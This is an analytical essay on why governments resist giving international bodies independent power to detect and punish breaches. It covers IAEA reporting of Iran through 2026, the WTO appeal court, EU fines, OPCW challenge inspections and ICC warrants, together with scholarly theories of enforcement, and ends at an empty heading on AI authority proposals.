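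The IAEA's Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The delay left time for diplomacy, but the report arrived fifteen months late. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block any action.

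By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged power station at Bushehr. In its report of 13 November, the agency concluded that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, Hürriyet Daily News). Before June 2025 the inspectors could at least say where the declared uranium was, though their inability to do so since then is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

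### Failures to detect and failures to act

The table lists the cases since 1991 in which the Board found a state in non-compliance.

| State and year | How the breach came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections after its defeat in war | Inspectors dismantled the programme under an existing embargo |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government reported its predecessor's secret experiment | The Council received a report for information only |
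| North Korea, 1993 | Inspectors' samples and American satellite images | The Council appealed for compliance without imposing penalties |
| North Korea, 2003 | It expelled the inspectors | The Council imposed no sanctions until the nuclear test of 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | It admitted a secret programme after talks with Britain and the United States | The Council welcomed its decision to disarm |
| Iran, 2005 | An opposition group revealed secret plants | UN sanctions from 2006, then the deal of 2015 |
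| Syria, 2011 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007, and inspectors later found uranium particles | The Council took no action |
| Iran, 2025 | Inspectors found uranium traces, partly after Israeli tips | Israel attacked the next day, and the Board reported Iran in 2026 |

The Arms Control Association also treats a Board resolution of June 2026, on access to the bombed Iranian sites, as a non-compliance finding.

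The agency failed to detect the programmes in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran until they were exposed by, respectively, a war, a confession, an air strike and, in 2002, an informant. None of these states had the Additional Protocol in force at the time, so their cases cannot show whether it would have revealed the programmes. The protocol did help in South Korea, where the government disclosed, after it took effect in 2004, that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium.

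Better inspection would have made little difference in North Korea in 1993 and 2003, in Syria in 2011 or in Iran since 2025. The Council had enough evidence to act in each case, but China opposed penalties every time, and Russia did too in every case except North Korea in 1993. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 and on North Korea after its nuclear test because all five permanent members agreed. Those sanctions probably helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal, but North Korea continued to build bombs.

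The Board has also sometimes chosen not to find a breach. It expressed serious concern about the South Korean experiments but did not declare non-compliance or report them to the Council. The experiments involved less than a gram of uranium, and South Korea had cooperated with the inspectors. But Romania had also cooperated, and the Board had reported it over about a tenth of a gram of plutonium that its former dictatorship had separated. South Korea was an American ally with a large nuclear industry, and it lobbied hard to avoid a referral.

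## Other bodies given troops, courts or inspectors, 1990–2026

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of international enforcement because a state that gives them up may risk its survival. Since 1990, governments have also designed or strengthened bodies that deal with trade, European law, chemical weapons and war crimes. In some of these bodies, governments gave up the right to block rulings against themselves, but they were much less willing to give up control of their troops.

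### Permission for a coalition

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the aggression was obvious and no permanent member of the UN Security Council protected Iraq. The Council had no troops of its own, so its *Resolution 678 (1990)* authorised "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq complied by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

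The coalition had to keep the Council informed, but Resolution 678 named no commander, set no limit on the force and gave no end date. In August the Council had asked navies enforcing the embargo to use the Military Staff Committee where appropriate. Resolution 678 left the Committee out, and Levin notes that the United States opposed putting the allied forces under the Committee's command. The United States supplied most of the troops, and the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February.

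Resolution 678 had no end date, and in 2003 the American and British governments cited it as part of their legal case for invading Iraq, an argument most international lawyers rejected. Either government could have vetoed any attempt to withdraw the resolution's permission to use force. The Soviet Union had asked for a withdrawal deadline in the 1947 force talks because it worried about troops staying too long. The Council has put time limits on many of its authorisations since Resolution 678.

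The Security Council could find Iraq in breach and order a penalty without its agreement. But it depended on states to volunteer to carry out the order, and the trade embargo depended on countries that could hardly afford it. By December 1990 a Council committee had made recommendations on requests for help from 18 of these countries, including India, Poland and Yemen.

### The attempt to revive Article 43

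The Gulf War made a UN force look possible again. In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended that the Security Council start negotiating Article 43 agreements, under which member states would keep forces on call for it. He argued that the end of the Cold War had removed the old obstacles and that such forces would deter aggressors. He admitted they might never be strong enough to face a major army, but thought they could deal with "a military force of a lesser order".

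The General Assembly's peacekeeping committee endorsed the idea. According to Levin, Russia was now the permanent member most in favour, while the United States and Britain hesitated. The reversal makes sense, because the Gulf War had shown that the United States could get the Council's approval and keep command of the operation. An Article 43 force would have given other governments more say over American troops and given Washington little that it lacked. The Council never opened the negotiations. Levin thinks it could still do so by a procedural vote, which no permanent member could veto, but governments would then have to agree on terms and ratify them.

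Boutros-Ghali also proposed smaller "peace-enforcement units" of volunteers from national armies to restore ceasefires that one side had broken. They would have carried heavier weapons than peacekeepers and served under the Secretary-General's command. According to the United Nations, some governments objected that such units would have to take sides, and doubted that his staff could command them. Others did not want to hold troops on call. In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in the Somali capital, Mogadishu. They were under American command, but Congress blamed the UN as well, and support for such operations fell sharply. In January 1995 Boutros-Ghali wrote that the UN could not run enforcement operations, except perhaps very small ones.

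### Why standby troops were not the UN's to use

The UN settled for a list of troops that governments might lend for peacekeeping. The United Nations' *Security Council Invites Member States to Provide Information* (1995) reports that 47 states had pledged 55,000 people by October 1995. Most were infantry, and the UN was short of transport and supply units. The UN had asked for most units within 30 days, but many governments needed more than 90.

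A pledge of troops did not oblige a government to send them, and this was a bigger problem than speed. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council decided to enlarge its peacekeeping force there. Boutros-Ghali later reported that none of the 19 governments with troops on standby at the time agreed to contribute.

The current register is stricter about training and equipment. At its highest level, a government declares that it can deploy a unit within 60 days without restrictions, and the UN pays it to keep the unit ready. But the UN's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* confirms that governments "retain the right to make the final decision" when the UN asks for the troops. If a government fails to send the unit in time, the UN may end the agreement, and the government loses only the payment. Training for Peace's *Conceptualising standby in multinational security arrangements* finds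 that deployment is more likely when others share the cost. Even then, governments weigh their own interests each time.

### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced a looser trade agreement in 1995. Under the old agreement, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) requires every member to agree before a complaint can be kept from a panel, normally of three experts. Rejecting the panel's ruling or refusing to authorise a penalty also requires every member to agree. That includes the country that won, so in practice the ruling stands. The designers of the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran later reversed the effect of the veto in a similar way.

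The WTO leaves it to the country that wins a dispute to impose the penalty. If the loser keeps breaking the rules, the winner may, as a last resort, raise tariffs on the loser's goods by roughly the value of the trade it is losing. This suits large economies. The United States and the European Union both retaliated in their disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, after arbitrators allowed the United States to target $7.5 billion of European trade a year and the European Union about $4 billion of American trade.

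Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, but tariffs on American goods would mainly have raised prices for its own people. The WTO later allowed it to suspend American copyrights and patents instead, but it had not done so by 2025.

Either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges. The drafters had removed the loser's veto over rulings, but members still appointed judges by ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment. The United States refused one judge a second term in 2016 and blocked all appointments from 2017. In August 2018 it rejected another reappointment, which reduced the court to three judges, the minimum needed to hear an appeal (Raja, 2018, *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment*).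 Two of the three finished their terms in December 2019, leaving one judge, and the court could no longer take new cases.

The Office of the US Trade Representative complained that the judges ignored a 90-day deadline for their reports, though it acknowledged that they had generally met it before 2011. It also accused them of inventing obligations members had never accepted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, other members shared some of these concerns, while the court's defenders blamed vague treaty language and a lack of resources. Some of the complaints were fair, but leaving seats empty could only make the delays worse.

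A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block it indefinitely by appealing to a court that has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did it a month later after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union and many other members have set up a substitute appeal system among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

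Until 2019, the WTO could independently decide on a breach and order a penalty, but it never carried out a penalty itself. It kept those two powers only as long as every large member let it appoint judges.

### Fines on members of the European Union

The European Union (EU) comes closest to independence at all four steps. Its executive, the European Commission, investigates breaches of EU law, but relies heavily on complaints and on what governments tell it. The EU's Court of Justice decides whether a member has broken the law, and since 1993 it has been able to fine a member that ignores its judgment. It first did so in 2000, fining Greece €20,000 a day over a toxic rubbish dump in Crete.

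In July 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend a chamber of its Supreme Court that could punish judges for their rulings. Poland did not fully comply, and in October the Court imposed a fine of €1 million a day. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, but its replacement met only some of the objections. The Court halved the daily fine in April 2023. The fine ended that June, when the Court gave its final judgment, and by then it totalled more than €500 million. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

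The fine probably helped to close the chamber, but Poland could afford it, as it was less than 0.1% of the country's annual economic output. The EU was also withholding far larger sums over concerns about Polish courts. It released up to €137 billion in early 2024, after voters had replaced the government and the new one had promised reforms. The change of government makes it hard to tell how much withholding the money mattered.

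The EU can deduct fines because it pays money to all its members. The UN can do little of this, since it depends on its members' dues. Even in the EU, only member governments can impose the harshest penalty, suspending a member's voting rights. All the other governments must first agree that the member has seriously breached the EU's basic values, and Hungary promised to block such a finding against Poland. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million plus €1 million a day for breaking asylum rules, and the Commission again deducted the money.

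### Inspectors for chemical weapons but not for germs

Governments also gave up a veto in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections, and its 41-state executive council has twelve hours to stop one by a three-quarters vote, or 31 states. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

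The inspectors can arrive in the accused state on as little as twelve hours' notice. The state then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, and in the meantime they watch vehicles leaving it. The state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. This protects military and commercial secrets better than free access would, but it gives a state that is cheating several days to remove evidence.

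No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 29 years. An accuser might reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors then found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. The accused state might also request an inspection of the accuser. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of having a secret chemical weapons programme, but it asked the OPCW only to analyse samples from the English site. Governments have found it safer to invite inspectors to their own territory, because they control the site being visited.

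The OPCW's power to establish the facts about chemical weapons use is independent on paper but largely untested. Its members can also find a state in breach without that state's consent. In 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. For stronger measures, the OPCW has to turn to its members or to the Security Council, where Russia had repeatedly protected Syria.

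The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to detect cheating but could expose business secrets and American defences against germ warfare. Much of this was plausible. A laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample, in the same equipment that it uses for vaccines, so inspectors cannot weigh what goes in and out as they do with plutonium.

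The United States also had secret projects to hide. The *New York Times* revealed in September 2001 that they included building a small germ factory in Nevada, which officials said was for defensive research. Other governments had objections to the draft too, but the American rejection ended the talks. None of the four steps is independent in this case, since a member that suspects another can only consult it or complain to the Security Council.

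### Arrest warrants without police

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which opened in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its prosecutor can open a case without asking the suspect's government, if judges approve. The Court can decide on charges and issue warrants independently, but it has no police. Its roughly 125 member states are obliged to carry out the warrants, and its investigators need governments to let them in. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members, but their citizens can face charges for crimes committed in a member's territory.

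| Date | Suspect | What the country concerned did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Vladimir Putin, president of Russia | Mongolia received him on an official visit |
| January 2025 | Osama Almasri, a Libyan police commander | Italy arrested him, then flew him home |
| March 2025 | Rodrigo Duterte, former president of the Philippines | The Philippines arrested him and sent him to The Hague |
| April 2025 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | Hungary received him and announced that it would leave the Court |
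| July 2025 | Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan prison official | Germany arrested him and handed him over in December |

Judges at the International Criminal Court found that Mongolia, Italy and Hungary had broken their obligations. The judges can report such a breach to the assembly of member states, but the assembly cannot fine anyone. A Mongolian spokesman had cited his country's dependence on imported energy, much of it from Russia, and the Court could not have threatened any penalty that outweighed this dependence.

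By the end of 2025 the United States had imposed sanctions on eleven of the Court's judges and prosecutors, mainly over the cases against Israelis. The sanctions can cut these officials off from banks and American companies.

Duterte's case shows that the Court can prosecute a former head of state. The Philippines had left the ICC in 2019, but the judges held that they could still try crimes committed while it was a member. They heard the charges against him in February 2026. The presidency had once protected him, and he lost what remained of that protection when his family quarrelled with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos, whose police arrested him.

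## How scholars explain states' refusal

Governments have refused to promise troops, open weapons sites or give up vetoes in very different circumstances, among allies as well as enemies, so political scientists have looked for common causes. Some think governments mainly fear having to fight for others. Others emphasise the risk that rivals will gain, that bad terms will last, that governments will lose control over officials, or that inspectors will learn secrets.

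### What collective security asks of a government

In a system of collective security, every member promises to act against any member that attacks another. In *Swords into Plowshares* (1956), the American political scientist Inis Claude set out what this requires. Each government must believe that a war anywhere endangers it. It must be willing to punish any aggressor, even a friend or an important trading partner, and give up its freedom to decide case by case whether to act. The other states together must also be able to defeat any single state with losses they could bear.

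Claude doubted that governments would often meet these conditions. The League's sanctions on Italy fit his argument, because France had good reason not to weaken a country it wanted as an ally against Germany. Nuclear weapons later made it practically impossible to defeat a superpower without unbearable losses, and Claude thought the veto was sensible because nobody could coerce the great powers.

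The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 is less of an exception to Claude's argument than it seems, because Iraq was much weaker than its opponents and had few allies, and the United States had its own reasons to fight. The argument explains little about inspections or trade rulings, which don't require anyone to go to war.

In 1966 Inis Claude suggested that the UN's main political role was "collective legitimization", meaning that it gives or withholds approval of what states do. This fits the Security Council's authorisations of force rather well, such as the one for the 1991 coalition against Iraq.

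### Gains that help a rival

Realists, who think that states mainly seek security because no world government protects them, offer a different explanation. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a government also cares how much its partners gain, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a simple formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap between those gains worries the state. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to one country and 8 to the other. If k is 1, the first country values the agreement at 2 and accepts it. If k is 2, as it might be when the partner is a likely enemy, it values the agreement at −1 and refuses, although the agreement would have made it richer.

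The Soviet position in the 1947 talks on a UN force fits this idea. A force with mostly American ships and bombers might have protected Soviet allies too, but it would have helped the United States more.

Grieco's main case was trade between the United States and the European Community, where both sides bargained hard over their shares of the gains. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds little evidence that either feared the other would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion. They may simply have wanted a better deal. Fearon adds that fear of a rival's gains can block an agreement only if the two sides can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance of power. Grieco's supporters have not explained when such a division is impossible.

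John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the most powerful states and have little influence of their own. On this view, great powers will accept enforcement against others and exempt themselves. The UN Charter's veto and the NPT's special treatment of the nuclear powers fit this pattern, as does the snapback of sanctions, which the permanent members accepted only for Iran.

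A harder case for Mearsheimer is the American decision to lift steel tariffs in December 2003, after the United States lost a WTO case and the European Union threatened to retaliate. The most powerful country in the world had obeyed a ruling it disliked. A realist could reply that the tariffs were also hurting American steel users, and that the United States later disabled the WTO's appeal court because it objected to the court's rulings.

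### Why a strong state might bind itself

John Ikenberry answered the realists in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that a state that wins a major war is unusually powerful for a time, and weaker states worry that it will dominate or abandon them. The victor can reassure them by joining institutions that limit what it may do and give them a say in its decisions. In return, they accept its leadership, so it doesn't have to coerce them. The victor may also keep favourable rules after its advantage has faded.

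Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to Western Europe and Japan through alliances and economic institutions. He thinks democracy helped, because foreign governments could follow American debates, lobby in Washington, and see that a president would find it difficult to abandon a commitment quickly.

The theory explains why a strong state would accept some limits, but such limits usually leave the state a way out. In 1945 the United States promised to consult others and follow common procedures, but it kept its veto. The Baruch Plan required much more trust, since the Soviet Union would have had to rely on an American promise to disarm later. The Soviet Union also had much less influence in Washington than Britain or France did.

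### Whether treaties need punishment

By the early 1990s, some scholars had concluded that the debate about coercion was largely irrelevant because states usually kept their treaties anyway. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) traced most breaches to unclear treaty language, governments' limited ability to carry out their promises, and social or economic changes governments could not control. They wanted to treat breaches as problems to solve through consultation, technical help and better information.

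They also had practical objections to sanctions. Only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions look unfair because they work best against weak countries. A government that retaliates may also lose the violator's help on a more important issue.

Some breaches fit this account. Romania's dictatorship carried out a secret plutonium experiment, and the government that replaced it reported the experiment voluntarily. Punishing the new government would have discouraged others from admitting breaches. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 fits much less well, since the request was clear and North Korea was able to open the sites.

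Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but gave a different reason for it, that governments tend to sign treaties that ask little more than they would have done anyway. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by three quarters and switches to easier pieces. The orchestra still makes few mistakes, but this does not prove that rehearsals are useless.

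They use the example of two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts the tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from cheating, whether or not that loss matches the harm to the victim.

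Arms control provides some support for the theory of Downs and colleagues. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers but let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons and the 1991 START treaty made deep cuts, yet neither contained penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so fast that the cuts may have been easier for Moscow than they seemed. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties.

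Their best example concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged at least three times the limit, and sometimes thirty times. The rules then changed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for a certificate and detain any ship without one. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and almost every owner complied.

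Inspectors could see a missing tank far more easily than an oil slick in mid-ocean, as Chayes and Chayes would point out. But the penalty mattered too, and a port could impose it without a vote in any international body. It also fell on shipowners, and governments probably find it easier to let foreign officials penalise companies than to accept penalties against themselves.

Downs and his co-authors argue that penalties are weak because leaders expect that they will sometimes want to break a rule themselves, for example when an industry offers political support in return for protection from imports. Leaders therefore prefer penalties large enough to prevent constant cheating but small enough to let them break a rule occasionally. One remedy would be a smaller organization that admits only states unlikely to need that freedom. The European Union, which has far fewer members than the UN, enforces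 its rules much more firmly.

### How detection and vetoes affect deterrence

A little arithmetic shows how much penalties matter. Suppose a government gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays on average when

10 × (1 − p) > 30 × p

This is true only if p is below 25 per cent. Above that level, an average government with no other motives would do better to keep the rules.

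If vetoes block four penalties in five, the average loss from getting caught falls from 30 to 6, and inspectors must detect more than 62.5 per cent of violations (10 ÷ 16) to make cheating unprofitable. This assumes that a cheater always loses its gain when caught, perhaps because inspectors remove the secret uranium. If it keeps the gain unless someone punishes it, even a government certain to be caught would have four chances in five of keeping 10 and one in five of losing 30, an average gain of 2.

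| Penalties that take effect | Detection needed if a caught cheater always loses its gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain unless punished |
|---|---|---|
| All | Above 25% | Above 25% |
| Half | Above 40% | Above 50% |
| One in five | Above 62.5% | No level is enough |

With the same numbers, if a cheater keeps its gain unless it is punished, even perfect inspectors can deter it only when more than a quarter of penalties take effect.

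Chayes and Chayes argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. But even if discovery wipes out the whole gain, a state that cheats is no worse off than if it had never tried. It needs another reason to hold back, such as concern for its reputation.

Heavier penalties could in principle make up for the vetoes. If a state caught cheating always loses its gain, a penalty of 150 that takes effect one time in five would bring the threshold back to 25 per cent. But a trade embargo five times as severe would also cost the countries imposing it much more, so more of them would want to block it.

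Governments can also punish a state without going through the Security Council. A government in the Middle East building a secret reactor may worry more about an Israeli air strike or American sanctions than about a UN resolution. The veto matters most for states that are too strong, or too well protected, for other governments to punish without the Council.

A government may also choose not to punish a violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, asked in the title of a 1961 article what would happen "After Detection". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, claims that the US government usually avoids acting on violations to protect negotiations. The institute wants a tougher policy, whereas Chayes and Chayes wanted less retaliation, but both describe governments as reluctant to retaliate.

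### Why better enforcement can make agreement harder

Many scholars in the 1980s thought that states could cooperate if they expected to deal with each other for a long time, because each could retaliate later if the other cheated. Fearon agrees that this expectation helps states keep an agreement, but argues that it can also delay one. Before governments can enforce a treaty, they have to choose its terms. If they expect those terms to last, they have reason to hold out for better ones.

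He models this as a contest between two states that can choose between two deals. Both would prefer either deal to none, but each wants a different one, and they lose something every year until one gives in. If neither gives in at once, the average delay is

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is how much more each state would get each year from its preferred deal, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future, which is low for patient states. In one of Fearon's examples, x − y is 1 and each state's cost is 5, so the average delay is 1 ÷ (10 × r) years.

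| Yearly discount rate | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year |
| 5% | 2 years |
| 1% | 10 years |

Reliable enforcement, like patience, gives governments more reason to hold out for better terms. They can accept mediocre terms in a weak treaty that will probably collapse in three years, since they can try again later, but they have much more to lose from such terms in a strong treaty that will bind them for fifty. Fearon concludes that states may find it harder to create an international regime the stronger they expect it to be.

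Fearon's model assumes that states are choosing between only two deals. Real negotiators can offer compromises between them, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory then gives no clear answer about delay. Even in his model, the states might settle at once. In talks among many countries, the others can leave out a country that holds out too long, which gives it a reason to compromise. But they could hardly leave the United States or the Soviet Union out of a treaty on nuclear weapons.

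Fearon's main case is the arms race of the 1950s. Neither superpower expected the other to disappear soon, so if the main obstacle had been cheating, both should have worked hard on better inspection. Instead, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return. He was willing to pay for an arms race because he expected better terms later.

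Snapback also fits Fearon's argument. The permanent members gave up their usual power to block sanctions, but only for ten years, so none of them had to worry about being bound by the rule forever. The UN Charter seems to fit less well, because it had no expiry date and the delegates finished it in about two months at San Francisco. The veto probably helped them agree, since it reduced what a great power could lose under a permanent treaty.

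Fearon also warns against judging the importance of enforcement only from serious negotiations. Governments that think nobody could enforce a deal may not bother to negotiate, or may do so only for show. Researchers who study serious negotiations will therefore find much bargaining over terms and little worry about cheating.

Drezner (2000) found that governments could agree to impose economic sanctions together, but the sanctions often failed because some governments later backed out or private traders ignored them. The UN sanctions on Iran since 2025 resemble this pattern, although Russia and China openly deny that they exist. Fearon's theory helps explain why states seldom agree to a strong enforcement system in advance, and Drezner's findings help explain why sanctions fail without one.

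### Keeping control of an international body

In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave two main reasons why governments do give some powers to international bodies. A permanent body can do some work more efficiently than governments that make new arrangements each time. It is also more independent than any one government, which makes its work more acceptable to others. For example, Iran might admit an IAEA inspector but would never admit one sent by the United States.

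This independence also creates a risk for governments, because the body can rule against them as well as their rivals. Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney examined the ways governments limit this risk in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets one party act on behalf of another. The party granting the authority worries that the other will neglect its work or pursue its own aims, much as a company's owners worry about its managers.

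| Means of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrow rules | The 1971 safeguards agreement usually limits routine inspections to strategic points |
| Reporting | The IAEA's director general reports to the Board |
| Appointments | The United States blocked new judges for the WTO's appeal court |
| Checks by another body | The OPCW's executive council can stop a challenge inspection |
| Money | Governments have withheld UN dues over operations or policies they opposed |

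Governments' controls over an international body often work even if only one large member wants to use them. If the body needs fresh agreement to fill its posts or renew its mandate, disagreement among members stops its work, as it did at the WTO's appeal court. Otherwise, in theory, disagreement gives officials more freedom, because governments cannot agree on new orders or on punishing an official who disobeys.

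Governments could therefore make a body more independent by changing what happens when they fail to agree. Judges could stay in office until members appointed successors, or last year's budget could continue automatically. Such rules might work because they would take away governments' easiest way of restraining the body, which is also why many governments would object to them.

Delegation theory explains these controls well, but it is less able to explain the EU's Court of Justice. Member governments gave the Court the power to fine them in the 1990s, after decades of rulings that many of them had disliked. They probably thought access to the common market was worth an occasional defeat, and each wanted the others to obey the rules. Few governments get comparable benefits from the UN.

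In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos compared the design of 234 randomly sampled agreements on economic, environmental, human rights and security matters. Some provide for formal punishment, but others leave it out even where members have good reason to cheat. She argues that cheaters may still be punished under treaties without such a clause, because powerful members can punish them informally. Treaties that do provide for punishment may leave it to the members, as the WTO does with retaliatory tariffs, or involve an international body, as the IAEA's Statute does.

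Her sample can show what governments put into treaties they concluded. It leaves out failed proposals such as the Baruch Plan, so it cannot show how many treaties failed because one side insisted on penalties.

### What inspectors might see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival governments refuse to let inspectors go everywhere when both sides would save money by not arming. Governments often say that they cannot disarm because a rival might cheat in secret, but such inspections would let the rival prove its honesty.

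Some scholars explain the refusal by a transparency-security trade-off, already visible in the Baruch talks, in which inspectors learn more than they need to. A team that searches a base for banned missiles may also discover how to attack the base, or how badly trained its soldiers are. According to an American envoy whom Fearon quotes, Khrushchev made the same point by saying that a mouse in a room with cheese would take it, whatever anyone promised.

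In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and a second state wants to stop it. An agreement between them can work only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but do not learn so much that the second state would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement.

In a made-up example, inspectors need to visit at least 20 bases a year to have a good enough chance of finding hidden missiles. If they visit more than 15, they will learn enough to help the other side plan a successful surprise attack. No number of visits is then both enough to find the missiles and safe for the inspected state. If 10 visits were enough, any number from 10 to 15 would work.

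In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspection revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would catch any cheating at once, so the other state would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and both would save the cost of an arms race. This result depends on the other state being able to respond once it discovers the cheating. The model does not cover whether a group of governments would vote to respond.

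Whether an agreement needs inspectors also depends on which weapons it limits. Between the world wars, an agreement on battleships needed none because foreign spies could check large ships well enough. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted wider inspection because it might have exposed British weaknesses, while France wanted inspection because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany stayed weak.

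Coe and Vaynman think Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s mainly because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The discovery that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover supports this view. But their model also requires some reward for good behaviour, and Iraq had little prospect of one after Albright's statement on sanctions. The lack of a reward may have mattered as much as the fear of spying.

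In principle, an independent inspectorate could weaken the link between inspection and spying by telling governments only whether a state was complying and keeping the details secret, as the IAEA has promised to do since the 1960s. The inspected state would still have to trust the inspectors to do so. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites has made this harder, even without proof that inspectors helped choose the targets.

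Another obstacle, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and governments do not want arms control to restrict the civilian ones. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that it would restrict their civilian nuclear industries, although neither was defending a weapons programme.

The obstacles can also shrink. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles might be an example, since the superpowers signed it less than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. It also let each side inspect the other's missile sites, and Soviet leaders had resisted such inspections for decades.

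Coe and Vaynman's theory better explains why states refuse inspection than why they refuse penalties. North Korea's neighbours knew enough in 1993 to act, but China still opposed sanctions. A complete explanation of that case must include China's wish to avoid a collapse or a war on its border.

### Ten reasons to refuse

The theories and the historical cases suggest ten reasons why a government might refuse to give an international body independent enforcement power. Several may apply at once, so removing one may not change the government's mind.

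1. **It may have to pay for other people's quarrels.** A binding order could require it to fight a friend or stop profitable trade over a conflict that does not threaten it.
2. **A hostile majority may turn the power against it.** The Soviet Union had this fear in the 1940s, when it could expect to lose most votes.
3. **A rival may gain more.** Even a useful scheme can leave a country weaker than a likely enemy.
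4. **It may not trust promises about the future.** If it disarms first, the others may fail to disarm, or may not help when someone cheats.
5. **Inspectors may learn its secrets.** Military secrets matter most to rivals at war or close to it, and commercial secrets can matter even among allies.
6. **Controls may hold back its industry.** Rules against weapons can restrict civilian technology that uses the same materials or machines.
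7. **The terms may last too long.** A government has more to lose from a bad agreement if it cannot easily escape or change it.
8. **It may want to break the rule itself.** Leaders often value this freedom even if they have no present plan to use it.
9. **Officials may go further than it intended.** Judges and inspectors can interpret their powers broadly, and a government may have no quick way to stop them.
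10. **Its constitution or its voters may not allow it.** President Wilson gave both reasons when he rejected a League army in 1919.

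## Proposals for an international AI authority, 2023–2026

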